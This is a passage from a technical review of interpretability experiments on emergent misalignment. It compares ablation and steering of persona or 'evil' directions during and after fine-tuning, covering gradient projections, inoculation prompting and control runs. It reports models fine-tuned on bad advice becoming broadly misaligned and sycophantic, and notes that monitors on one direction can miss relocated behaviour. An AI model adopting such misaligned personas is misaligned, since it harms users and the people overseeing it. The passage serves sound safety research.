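Singh and colleagues introduced clamping, the first clear method for setting activations directly throughout training. They took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

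The model is a transformer with two layers, each with eight attention heads that work in parallel, and no feed-forward blocks. A training sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, as in "A 0 B 1 A". The correct output is the label that followed that character, here 0. Labels change at random between sequences, so the model can't succeed by memorising them. An induction head solves the task by finding the label after the earlier copy of the character and passing it to the output. It relies on first-layer heads that copy each character's identity onto the label after it. During training, the model guesses between the two labels for a while, so accuracy stays near 50% before jumping to 99.99%.

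By the end of training, all eight second-layer heads behave to some extent like induction heads. Ablating any one of them makes almost no difference, and even removing Head 3, the strongest, lowers accuracy by only a point or two. But the model reaches about 98% accuracy with only Head 3 active in that layer, about the same as with the other seven and no Head 3. Singh and colleagues warn that simple knock-out tests can wrongly dismiss a component when others can make up for its loss.

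They then retrained the network from the same initialization with only one second-layer head active throughout, and repeated this for each head. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, though somewhat later than the full network. Removing all the heads but a weak one from the finished model lowers accuracy, because the weak head can't do the whole task with the weights it has. If the other seven are instead absent throughout training, the remaining head learns to do the whole task, so removing them only delays learning.

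A head's importance in the finished network also doesn't reliably predict how well it learns alone. Head 1 is the second strongest in ordinary training but the third slowest to learn on its own. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may help Head 1 form sooner. Importance also changes during training. When they cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, the finished model's accuracy fell by only 0.01%, but at earlier checkpoints that path helped reduce the loss.

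Clamping can also supply a computation instead of removing one. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a program that must learn three vectors from their product. The error falls slowly at first, because improving one vector helps little while the others are wrong, and then drops suddenly. If the researcher fixes two of the vectors at their correct values, the error in the third falls smoothly from the start. A sudden drop is therefore a sign that several parts are still being learned together. In the transformer, Singh and colleagues supplied different parts of the computation from the first training step and watched how the model learned the rest.

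| Supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop in loss over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
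| The first-layer computation and label copying | Close to smooth |
| Everything needed to find the right label | Smooth |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden jump: the first-layer computation, the matching of the current character to its earlier copy, and the copying of the label. They then tested this by changing the data. Adding more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding more labels did the reverse.

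Clamping one first-layer head to attend to the previous token changed little, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help the model learn label copying. A researcher who ablates a direction in a language model could likewise block something useful without knowing it.

There is some reason to expect less substitution in the misalignment experiments. In the character task, the loss directly rewards the behaviour under study, so training will build it in whichever head is left. Nothing in a dataset of bad medical advice directly rewards a model for advocating the eradication of humanity. If ablation blocks the mechanism through which the model learns that behaviour alongside the narrow task, training puts no direct pressure on the model to relearn it. There may still be indirect pressure, because the general solution tends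 to reach a lower loss than the narrow one.

### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

In related research on factual knowledge, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing results didn't predict which layer was best to edit. In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which spoils the answer, and then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the right answer back, the fact seems to be stored there, so that layer's weights seem the natural ones to edit to change the fact.

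The mismatch makes sense because tracing measures what a layer contributes with fixed weights, while an edit depends on what new weights at that layer could do. According to the study, a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that the location was necessary or that another would have worked less well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines the converse inference, from a successful edit to a location. By the same reasoning, the direction with the most influence on a finished model isn't necessarily the best one to ablate during training.

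### A persona subspace during and after fine-tuning

For emergent misalignment, Nadaf comes closest to comparing the two timings. To find the subspace, Nadaf had the original model process identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because only the prompts differed, any difference in the activations over a response came from the description of the writer. The subspace consists of the main directions of these differences, up to four at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

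Ablating the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Ablating it in a finished model reduced them from 27.9% to 17.7%, the 36% reduction described earlier. The starting rates differ slightly because the finished model was a misaligned model that other researchers had already published, not one of Nadaf's own baseline runs. The rates are close enough for an informative comparison, but the two results come from models with different weights, and the second comes from a single model.

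The training-time result doesn't look like a mere delay. Singh and colleagues' one-head networks caught up with the full network, whereas Nadaf's ablated model stayed at 0.0% at every checkpoint in the first pass through the data and reached only 0.024% after a second, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. This is only limited reassurance, because the ablated model also failed to show the narrow behaviour. If it learned little from the bad advice, more training of the same kind wouldn't necessarily change that.

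Both readings already mentioned could explain the gap between 36% and 100%. If the finished model has other routes to misalignment, perhaps fine-tuning depends on the subspace at first, then spreads the behaviour across other parts of the network. The subspace would then matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it. If ablation is instead weaker on a finished model, perhaps because layers between the three ablated ones write the same information back into the residual stream, the gap is not evidence about learning.

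Nadaf also tested whether the subspace is enough to cause misalignment, by adding its leading direction to a model with no harmful fine-tuning. A dose of 0.3 shifts each activation at the three layers by 30% of the typical activation length. At doses of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers were misaligned. A random vector of equal length produced no misaligned answers. At 0.5 the rate fell to 5.4%, but only because most answers were incoherent. Of the few coherent answers, 87.4% were misaligned.

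This is strong evidence that the original model already contains a direction that can produce broad misalignment. It is weaker evidence about how training produces that misalignment. Adding the direction at the highest strength tested made the model more misaligned than fine-tuning did. The researcher chose that strength, so the resulting change in activations need not resemble any change caused by training on bad advice.

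### Ablation and transplant in a larger model

Drake and Eberstadt ablated a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They chose this model because the version fully fine-tuned on insecure code was almost never misaligned, leaving little to remove. Ablation in the most effective band of layers cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left them near 22%. A direction from a model trained on insecure code didn't remove the behaviour, so the effect was specific to the model's own direction.

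When they ablated the direction in all layers, the rate fell further, to 3.1%. This suggests that the size of an "after" effect depends partly on how thoroughly the direction is removed, so Nadaf's ablation at three layers may also have been too weak to show the subspace's full role. But the wider ablation made answers less coherent, and Drake and Eberstadt count an answer as misaligned only if it is coherent, then divide by all answers. Some of the extra reduction could therefore come from misaligned answers becoming incoherent.

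Nobody has tested removal throughout training in the setting that produced these results. Drake and Eberstadt ablated a direction throughout training, but in a LoRA run on insecure code, where 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. For medical advice, their only training-time test against the direction steered a 7B model away from it, which increased misalignment. The fall from 21.4% to 9.8% therefore doesn't establish how much misalignment training without the direction would produce.

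In a second experiment, they transplanted a direction from one model into another that shared only its pretraining. They needed a different recipient because the source, a base model without instruction tuning, mostly became incoherent when steered. Across three seeds, the transplant produced 2.83% misaligned answers on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They excluded a fourth seed because only one of its 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned, too few to estimate a direction. The effect is small, but it appeared on all eight evaluation questions, and a sentiment direction did not produce it.

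The recipient hadn't gone through the source's fine-tuning, so the transplant shows that the direction has some causal effect of its own. That effect also depends on timing. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model towards the direction while training it on insecure code, the finished model was no more misaligned than one steered along a random direction. The contrast is tentative because the scales differ and this run had one seed, but it is what the rationale for preventative steering predicts.

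Evidence from finished models alone can still seem to explain training completely. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied models that learn to trust a document in the prompt over a conflicting memorised fact. They estimated a direction for this behaviour before training, then subtracted it from the trained models. In a 1.5B model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, 42.5% of answers followed the document after this subtraction, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction. The direction also barely rotated during training, with a cosine similarity to its starting orientation of at least 0.968.

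This supports Gupta and Gupta's claim that the trained models use mechanisms that were already there. However, they didn't train a model with the direction removed, and the same data might have taught such a model the behaviour in another way. They also note that a stable direction doesn't rule out new computation along directions they didn't measure.

### Four possible outcomes

A researcher who tests both timings can get one of four results. The table treats each effect as present or absent, although real effects are often partial.

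| Ablation in the finished model | Ablation throughout training | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour falls | Expression and prevention; formation is a good candidate explanation |
| Misbehaviour falls | Misbehaviour still develops | Expression only; training can produce the behaviour without the direction |
| Little change | Misbehaviour falls | Prevention only; the direction may matter for learning but not for use |
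| Little change | Misbehaviour still develops | Neither expression nor prevention |

The formation claim is most plausible when ablating the direction reduces misbehaviour both during and after training, but these results don't prove it. The direction can carry misbehaviour in the finished model even if ablating it during training works by making the data harder to learn in general. The researcher still has to show that the model comes to rely more on the direction in ordinary training, and that the ablated model learned everything else in the data. Nadaf's results show this pattern, with a much larger effect during training than after it.

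If ablating the direction suppresses the behaviour in the finished model but ablating it throughout training does not, the direction is a reasonable target for monitoring or inference-time steering but a poor one for prevention. This happens in the two-cue model, and in Singh and colleagues' network when only a weak head is left. The developer should also look at what replaced the direction, because a monitor on the original direction could miss the same behaviour in the retrained model.

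The opposite pattern, where only ablation during training works, has at least three possible explanations. One is scaffolding, meaning that the model needed the direction to learn the behaviour and then stopped using it. A component's role can fade in this way. In Singh and colleagues' network, the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output helped early and hardly mattered later, although this doesn't show that the network needed that path to learn. A second explanation is redundancy, where several directions carry the behaviour in the finished model but ordinary training can't build the others without this one. The ablation may also have simply stopped the model from learning. Whatever the reason, a developer who only wants the behaviour gone can use the method, provided the model still learns its task.

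A direction can be relevant to training even when neither ablation changes much, as head 3 shows. The finished network barely needs head 3, and networks trained without it learn the task, yet in ordinary training it emerges first and can perform the task almost entirely by itself. A direction could play the same role in emergent misalignment. The historical half of the formation claim would then be true, but ablating the direction would still not prevent the misalignment.

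## Separating the effect on activations from the effect on gradients

In the forward pass, an intervention during training alters the activations that later layers use, so the model makes different errors on the training data. In the backward pass, it can also alter the gradients that earlier layers receive, so a given error changes the weights differently. If ordinary training builds a behaviour by learning to use a direction, then blocking gradients along that direction should prevent the behaviour even when the forward pass stays the same. Some researchers have altered the two passes separately.

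### What ablation does to learning

Let h be the residual stream at the layer where the researcher intervenes, and let v be a direction of length 1. Ablation replaces h with h′ = Ph, where P = I − vvᵀ and I is the identity matrix. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the activation that later layers receive. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂h = Pᵀg = Pg.

Earlier layers therefore receive the gradient Pg, which has no component along v. For example, if v is (1, 0) and g is (0.5, −0.2), then Pg is (0, −0.2).

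Ablation affects the later weights differently. Suppose that a later component computes a = Rh′ with a weight matrix R, ignoring the normalization step that usually comes first. If δ is the gradient with respect to a, the gradient for R is δh′ᵀ. Multiplying this by v gives δ(h′·v), which is zero because h′ has no component along v. Gradient descent therefore leaves Rv, the component's response to v, unchanged, and that response returns when the researcher switches the ablation off.

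Real fine-tuning follows this only approximately. The Adam optimizer rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its update can have a component along v even when the gradient has none. With LoRA, the correction to R is BA. The gradient for A has no component along v, but A starts from random values, so BAv can change as training updates B for other reasons. The response to v may therefore drift a little as a by-product.

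Later layers can also write v again, which is a larger gap in the ablation. If f is the next layer's contribution, the stream after that layer is Ph + f(Ph), and f(Ph) can have a component along v. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of a finished model and ablated it at all 80 layers. Nadaf ablated the persona subspace at only three of 48 layers during training. The layers in between could write to the subspace and use it before the next ablation, and the layers after the last ablated one were unconstrained. Misalignment stayed at zero anyway, so either this route was hard to learn or the training data did little to encourage it.

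Training can also move a concept to a different direction at the same layer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, worked out how this happens in a two-layer linear network. The network has already learned to rely on a spurious feature, and training then continues with that feature's direction ablated. The feature's representation in the hidden layer regrows at the rate

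−(Pw) · mean(error × feature),

where w is the vector of output weights. Both factors are large from the first step. The part of w that survives ablation has to be large, because the network uses it to read legitimate features. The error correlates with the spurious feature because the predictions have just lost it. A perfect ablation therefore doesn't delay the regrowth, and the feature reappears along a direction that the network already reads.

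If training runs to convergence, the network returns to its original reliance on the spurious feature. A short run can end with less reliance if that feature correlates with legitimate ones, because the network at first partly compensates with the legitimate features and shifts back only slowly. Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining. The old representation stays frozen throughout training. If the researcher switched the ablation off after a full regrowth, the network would have both the old and new copies and rely on the feature twice as much as before, much as the two-cue model overshot when training continued with x1 ablated.

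This is a pessimistic model of emergent misalignment because its loss directly rewards the spurious feature. But it shows that Pg blocks learning along only one direction, so training can reintroduce the concept along another.

### What steering does to learning

Steering replaces h with h + εv. The added term is a constant, so the gradient passes back to earlier layers unchanged. It is, however, the gradient at a shifted activation. For small ε, its component along v is approximately

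v·g(h + εv) ≈ v·g(h) + ε vᵀHv,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation. Suppose v·g(h) is negative, so that gradient descent would raise the activation along v. If the loss curves upwards in that direction, a large enough ε makes the sum positive, and gradient descent lowers the activation instead.

When εv is added to the layer's activation h, the weights that take the result as input have the gradient δ(h + εv)ᵀ = δhᵀ + εδvᵀ. On every token, the extra term εδvᵀ changes how these weights respond to v, even if the token's own activation has no component along v.

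A one-dimensional example shows how much the dose matters. Let c be the model's own activation along v, starting at c = 0. During training, the intervention adds a dose ε, so the output is c + ε. The loss is ½(c + ε − 1)², where the target of 1 represents the malice in the training data.

| ε during training | Initial loss | Gradient for c | Final c, and output without the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
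| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

With ε = 1, the vector supplies exactly the malice needed to fit the data, so the model has nothing to learn. With ε = 2, the initial loss is as high as with no vector, but the gradient has the opposite sign, and the trained model is less malicious than the original. If training had changed only how strongly later layers respond to v, and not c, the output without the vector would have stayed at 0. So the result of steering also depends on which weights training changes.

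### The two halves of concept ablation

Concept ablation changes both the forward and backward passes. Its inventors separated these changes with two diagnostic variants, which they described in a reply on *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. In the detached projection, the model subtracts v(v·h) as usual, but the backward pass treats the subtracted vector as a constant. In the gradient-only projection, the forward pass is ordinary, and the gradient loses its component along v.

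| Operation | What later layers receive | What earlier layers learn from | Can later weights learn to read v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | h | g | Yes |
| Full ablation | Ph | Pg | No |
| Detached projection | Ph | g | No |
| Gradient-only projection | h | Pg | Yes |
| Steering | h + εv | g | Yes, with an extra εv term |

Here g is always the gradient at the activation that later layers receive, so it differs from row to row.

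The inventors tried both variants on their two models. In one model, the detached projection worked almost as well as full ablation, while the gradient-only projection did not work. In the other, the detached projection gave about as much misalignment as ordinary fine-tuning, while the gradient-only projection recovered most of the benefit. The method therefore apparently prevented the behaviour in a different way in each model.

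Ablating to zero can steer the model towards misalignment, as in the earlier example with benign answers at −3. A commenter therefore proposed two checks that need no training: whether ablation makes the original model's answers worse, and whether it makes misalignment features more active. The inventors replied that the method only needs to stop a subspace from affecting the output, and that setting the subspace to any constant value would do this. They agreed that the choice of constant could still matter, because it could change what the model has to learn.

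After seeing the results of the two variants, the commenter predicted that ablation steers towards misalignment in the model where the detached projection worked, and away from it or in an unrelated direction in the other model. The inventors then steered both models during training with the average component that ablation removes. Subtracting this component, as ablation does on average, worked in the first model, and adding it worked in the second. This fits the prediction, although they had to multiply the component by about three to five to get close to the full effect. They had not directly tested how ablation affects the original models' answers.

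The algebra suggests why the detached projection behaves so differently in the two models. Earlier weights receive a gradient along v, but the projection removes any change they make to v·h before it reaches later layers. The changes therefore don't reduce the error that produced the gradient, and they can accumulate. Higher values of v·h mean more misalignment. If the training data favour a value above zero, v·h keeps rising, and the model is misaligned once the projection is off. If the data favour a value below zero, v·h keeps falling. The detached projection would then prevent misalignment only in the second case, where zero is already more misaligned than the data favour, as the commenter predicted.

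Setting the component to zero also causes problems in finished models. *Centered Ablation* (2026) calls directional ablation erratic and describes an earlier fix that sets the component to its average on benign prompts. The same change would be a useful control during training. If h′ = Ph + mv for a constant m, earlier layers receive the gradient Pg whatever the value of m. A researcher could therefore vary only the activation's fixed component along v while still blocking the gradient along v. If m is not zero, later weights can again learn to respond to v, but only as a constant.

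### Reversing the gradient along the evil vector

Grant and colleagues measured the backward pass under preventative steering in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each token in the first 200 malicious training examples, they took the cosine between −∂L/∂h, the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation, and the evil vector. A positive cosine means the gradient amplifies the activation along the vector, and a negative cosine means the gradient attenuates it. The average cosine was 0.0122 in ordinary training and −0.0214 with the evil vector added at layer 20.

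A random vector of the same length also produced an attenuating gradient along its own direction, as expected from the curvature term. But the gradient in that direction had been close to zero beforehand, so there was nothing to reverse.

Gradient descent changes weights that all tokens share, so an activation doesn't simply move along its own gradient. To check that the reversal carried over, Grant and colleagues took one step of plain gradient descent with and without steering, then measured activations with the vector switched off. Steering turned the change away from the evil vector in 88% of examples at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. After full training runs, activations along the vector were 7.0 units lower in the steered model than in the original model, and 5.7 units higher in the undefended model.

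The reversal therefore has a lasting effect on the activations, but it is a small part of the change steering makes to the gradient. Grant and colleagues calculate that at most about 8% of the squared size of the gradient change lies along the evil vector.

To test whether the sign of the gradient's component along the evil vector matters, they edited that component directly at every layer and token. They forced it to be attenuating, forced it to be amplifying, or removed it, which they call neutralizing. They did this in training with no defence, with preventative steering, and with inoculation prompting, in which a prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and is absent afterwards. The table gives evil scores out of 100 after one epoch, or one pass through the malicious data.

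| Defence | Gradient unedited | Attenuating | Amplifying | Neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

In undefended training, the same edits along a random direction left the score between 90.2 and 91.8. Forcing the gradient to be amplifying produced a score of 97.7 even when the training data were harmless. The sign of the gradient along the evil vector can therefore control whether the model acquires the trait.

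Grant and colleagues rightly limit this conclusion to the direction of the effect. The edited runs lasted one epoch, compared with three for the main runs. Forced amplification cut the undefended model's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0, while forced attenuation cut it to 81.8. When they continued the attenuation for three epochs, the activation along the vector went from −22.8 to −859.8 and coherence fell to zero. Forcing the sign is a much cruder intervention than steering, which it is meant to explain. The edit imposes the same sign at every step, whatever the model has already learned, whereas the attenuating gradient under steering shrinks as the model adapts, from −0.0226 at the start to −0.0040 at the end.

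The neutralized runs are more informative about how the evil persona forms. These runs apply the gradient-only projection at every layer. If ordinary training produced the persona by following the gradient along this vector, removing that gradient should have prevented it, but the score barely changed. Steering alone had lowered the score by 66.4 points. Neutralizing under steering raised it by 19.6 points, so about 70% of the protection remained without any gradient along the vector.

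This doesn't show that undefended training doesn't need the direction. A gradient with no component along v can still raise the activation along v, because the weights inside a layer can learn to use output weights that already write v more heavily. Later weights can also learn to respond more strongly to v. Measuring v·h in the neutralized model would help distinguish these routes from a persona built along other directions.

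The gradient-only projection may have worked in one of the concept-ablation models and failed here because the training data differ. That model was trained on insecure code, which a model can write without being broadly misaligned, whereas openly malicious advice is itself an example of the trait. Blocking one route to misalignment might be enough for a model trained on insecure code to learn only the narrow task, but when the data is malicious advice, the loss directly rewards any other route to malice. The projection also used different directions, principal components in the concept-ablation model and a persona vector here.

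The initial gradient isn't a reliable guide to prevention in other settings either. For sycophancy on the same model, ordinary training began with a slightly attenuating gradient of −0.0013, but the model still became sycophantic. The hallucination vector shifted the gradient strongly but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inoculation prompting shifted the gradient less than steering did, yet the evil score was 0.9 with inoculation prompting and 55.8 with steering.

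### Loss and "explaining away"

The usual rationale for preventative steering is that the vector explains away the malice in the training data. If so, the model should predict malicious examples better with the vector than without it.

Inoculation prompts pass this test. Grant and colleagues found that these prompts lowered the original model's average loss on malicious data from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83. Preventative steering fails the test at the strength used in the main experiments, where it raised the loss to 3.97. A random vector of equal length raised the loss almost as much, to 3.94, but gave almost no protection, so a higher loss isn't protective in itself. Weaker steering lowered the loss, which reached its minimum at ε = 0.75, but protection kept improving at higher strengths, where the loss was rising.

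The loss and the gradient are closely related. Steering adds εv at every token position t, so the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ_t ⟨∇L, v⟩,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the activation at position t. The loss stops falling at exactly the strength where the summed gradient along v changes sign. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than best fits the data, and gradient descent responds by lowering the model's own activation along v. This is the ε = 2 row of the one-dimensional example.

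A rising loss and a reversed gradient are not two independent pieces of evidence, because the relation between them follows from calculus. Grant and colleagues still had to test whether their average cosine, which weights every token equally, tracks the sum. Across 44 loss curves with different vectors, data and prompts, the average cosine changed sign within 0.41 units of ε of the curve's minimum.

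So preventative steering seems to do more than make the trait unnecessary to learn. The best evidence is its effect on a model that already has the trait. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on malicious data, then trained it further on the same data. Steering during this second stage left the model's evil score 61.0 points lower than further training without a defence did. Rotating among three inoculation prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points. Steering's large effect is what we'd expect from overshooting, since removing the need to learn malice shouldn't make a malicious model much less malicious.

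The explaining-away account could still be partly right. The loss is an average over all the tokens in an answer, most of which may have little to do with malice. A vector could make the malicious tokens easier to predict and the others harder. Grant and colleagues leave this possibility open.

### A formal version of explaining away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, state the account mathematically for training that maximizes a reward while penalizing departures from the original model. If π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, the best possible trained model is

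π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose that part of the reward comes from an unwanted concept u, such as flattery. Bhalla and colleagues estimate how much u favours an answer by steering the original model towards u:

A(x, y) = log π₀(y|x, steered) − log π₀(y|x).

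They then replace r with r − λA, where λ sets the size of the correction. This divides u's contribution out of the factor, so the best model no longer gains from expressing u.

They adapt this to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(βΔ + λΔA).

The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λΔA), where σ is the logistic function, Δ is how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, and ΔA is the difference in A between the two answers. At the start, Δ is zero, so this factor is 0.5 if λΔA is also zero. If the unwanted concept favours the preferred answer so much that λΔA = 2, the factor falls to about 0.12, and the pair has about a quarter of its usual influence.

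The measurements of Grant and colleagues don't obviously fit this formula. At their main strength, steering made the malicious answers less likely, so A was negative on average for the data it was supposed to explain. Subtracting a negative score would increase the reward for malice. A defender of the account could reply that only relative likelihoods matter. If steering makes malicious answers slightly less likely and benign answers much less likely, with the lost probability going to incoherent text, it still makes malicious answers more likely relative to benign ones. Testing this would require comparing malicious and benign answers to the same prompts.

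In the formula, steering appears only in a fixed correction that the researcher calculates from the original model, whereas preventative steering adds the vector to the forward pass during training, so the weights can adapt to it. The formula describes an ideal end point but doesn't show whether gradient descent with the vector present reaches it.

Bhalla and colleagues treat concept ablation, inoculation prompting and data filtering as versions of the same idea, though the methods they tried gave quite different results. They also assume that the concepts in the reward are sufficiently independent and trace their main failures to cases where this is false. For example, targeting one kind of formatting often changed others.

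Even where the formal account holds, it concerns which answers a model gives, not which direction produces them. A steering vector that makes flattering answers more likely during training can reduce the incentive to learn flattery, even if ordinary training would have learned it along an unrelated direction. The inventors of concept ablation make a similar point, that preventative steering could work with vectors that ordinary fine-tuning would never have learned.

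### Projecting the weight gradient

Nadaf tested a third place to block learning, the output matrices through which the attention and feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream. Nadaf fine-tuned only these matrices and removed the persona subspace from their gradients, so that their updates could not write along it. The forward pass was unchanged. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% when Nadaf trained the same matrices without the restriction. It learned most of the narrow task, with an adherence of 0.819 compared with 0.902.

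Ablating the subspace from the activations had reduced misalignment to 0.0%, so Nadaf concludes that the subspace matters for what the model reads and not for where the weight updates write. The result counts against the simplest version of the formation claim, in which training creates misalignment by adding weights that write the persona directly. But the activation along the subspace can still change when direct writes are blocked, because an updated matrix can write along another direction that later layers already turn into the persona.

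Besides placing the block differently, Nadaf trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix in the activation experiment but only on the two output matrices in the weight-gradient experiment. The two experiments' baselines are similar, at 27.7% and 26.7%, so training only the output matrices is enough to produce the behaviour. Still, the contrast between 0.0% and 26.6% confounds the effect of the projection with the effect of which weights could adapt. Running the activation ablation with only the output matrices trainable would remove this confound.

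Nadaf also kept only the part of the weight gradient inside the subspace. This gave 11.5% misaligned answers and a narrow adherence of 0.507. Direct writes along the subspace can therefore produce some misalignment, even though training can produce the usual amount without them.

### Prevention without the formation claim

Several mechanisms could prevent misbehaviour even if ordinary training would never have built it along the chosen direction. One is overshooting, where the model learns to counteract the steering vector and keeps that adjustment after the vector is removed. This requires only that the original model already responds to the vector, so that adding it changes the errors on the training data. Steering or a prompt can also produce the trained behaviour directly, leaving the model less to learn, whichever internal route it would otherwise have used.

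Ablation can work like steering when setting a component to zero moves activations in the misaligned direction, as it may in one of the two concept-ablation models. Ablation can also stop the model from learning much from the data, and Nadaf's experiment can't rule this out.

A successful gradient-only projection is harder to explain without the formation claim. It starts with the same activations and errors as ordinary training, so the vector can't account for errors the model would otherwise learn to correct, and the choice of zero doesn't matter. The result in the other concept-ablation model is therefore the best support for formation among these experiments, but it is a single case, and the projection may have blocked other useful learning in the same subspace. For the evil persona, the same operation had almost no effect, so the success of preventative steering there is little evidence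 that ordinary training depends on a gradient along the evil vector.

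## Choosing the control runs

Ablation and steering each change several things about training at once, so a comparison with ordinary training can't show which change mattered. A control run replaces one ingredient of the intervention and keeps the others. If an explanation relies only on the ingredients that were kept, it predicts the same outcome for the control run and the full intervention, so a difference between the two counts against it. It makes sense to start with controls that test the broadest explanations and then add controls for narrower ones.

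### Ordinary training through the same code

Training without the intervention shows whether the data produce the misbehaviour at all, and sometimes they don't. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned. The same code presented as teaching material gave 4.5% to 8.0%, which reverses the pattern that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o. An intervention that brought the insecure-code figure to zero would have prevented misaligned answers, but probably not ones caused by the bad intent that the code implies.

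For the ablation experiment, Nadaf used bad financial advice, which gave a misalignment score of 27.7%. Before the experiment, Nadaf checked that a published misaligned model scored at least 15% on the same questions with the same judge, and it scored 27.9%. Without this check, a score of zero could mean that the judge misses misaligned answers.

Both runs should also use the same software. Researchers usually intervene through hooks, which are small functions that run at chosen layers during the forward pass. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that abandon correct answers, uses the same implementation for both conditions and varies only whether the hooks are present. It intervenes on finished models, but the precaution applies equally to training. A hook can also fail to run, which produces an ordinary fine-tuned model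 with the wrong label, so Nadaf counts the hook's calls and rejects any run where the count is zero.

### A random direction

Intervening on any direction disturbs the model to some extent. Steering moves activations to unusual values, and ablation destroys whatever information the direction carried. Researchers apply the same operation to a random direction to test whether this disturbance alone prevents the misbehaviour.

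For steering, the random vector should have the same norm (length) as the target vector, because the length determines how far each activation moves. For ablation, the length of v doesn't matter, because the formula first rescales v to length 1. A "norm-matched" random ablation therefore matches only the number of dimensions removed (the rank).

Grant and colleagues steered with a random vector of the same norm as the evil vector while training on malicious data, and the model kept 98% of the evil score that ordinary training produced. This result counts against the explanation that any disturbance of that size would protect the model. It also counts against the explanation that the vector acts as a cue, so that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present. If any cue were enough, the random vector should have worked too.

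A more meaningful cue could still play some part. Grant and colleagues trained their models with one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and tested them with a different one. Under the new prompt, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the model trained with the evil vector, but by only 6.7 points for the undefended model. Some of the evil behavior that remained after steering therefore depended on the training context.

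Steering along random directions can also change behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7B model on bad medical advice, 21.8% to 26.8% of its answers were misaligned, depending on the seed. Steering along random directions lowered this to between 15.5% and 19.4%, while steering away from the misalignment direction raised it to about 50%. The effect of choosing the misalignment direction is therefore about 30 points when compared with random directions, rather than the 25 suggested by a comparison with ordinary training.

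In general, the total reduction in misbehaviour splits into two parts:

Y(none) − Y(target) = [Y(none) − Y(random)] + [Y(random) − Y(target)].

The total effect is the sum of the generic effect of the operation and the effect of using the target direction instead of a random one. In Nadaf's ablation experiment, the generic effect accounts for 0.2 of the 27.7 points, and the choice of direction accounts for the other 27.5.

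Nadaf used the same random subspace for all three training seeds, so the spread across seeds reflects variation in training, not in the choice of subspace. This probably matters little here. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√5120, or 0.014, so one random subspace is much like another. But having so little overlap with any fixed direction also makes a random subspace easy for the model to do without.

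### A random direction that the model uses

How much a model uses a subspace can be measured by the share of the activations' squared length that lies in it. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, this share is

u(Q) = mean of ‖Qᵀh‖² / mean of ‖h‖².

For a random subspace of rank k in d dimensions, the share averages k/d. With rank 4 and 5,120 dimensions, this is about 0.08%, so ablating the subspace removes almost nothing.

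The activations have a much larger component in the persona subspace than along a typical random direction. Nadaf had planned to rely on steering instead of ablation if the median projection onto every direction in the subspace was below 5% of the activations' typical length. At least one direction reached 5%, compared with about 1% for a typical random direction. Nadaf acknowledges that the random control therefore can't distinguish "this direction in particular" from "a direction the model measurably uses", and that no usage-matched control was run. Perhaps ablating any heavily used subspace would have kept the model from learning the bad advice.

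*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) studies how perturbations affect the model and offers a way to build a better control. It replaces uniformly random directions with differences between pairs of activations, which are either real or drawn at random with the covariance of real ones. If concepts correspond to directions, these differences are mixtures of directions that the model uses. For a training experiment, a researcher could generate many of these differences and keep those that carry as much variance as the target direction but overlap little with it.

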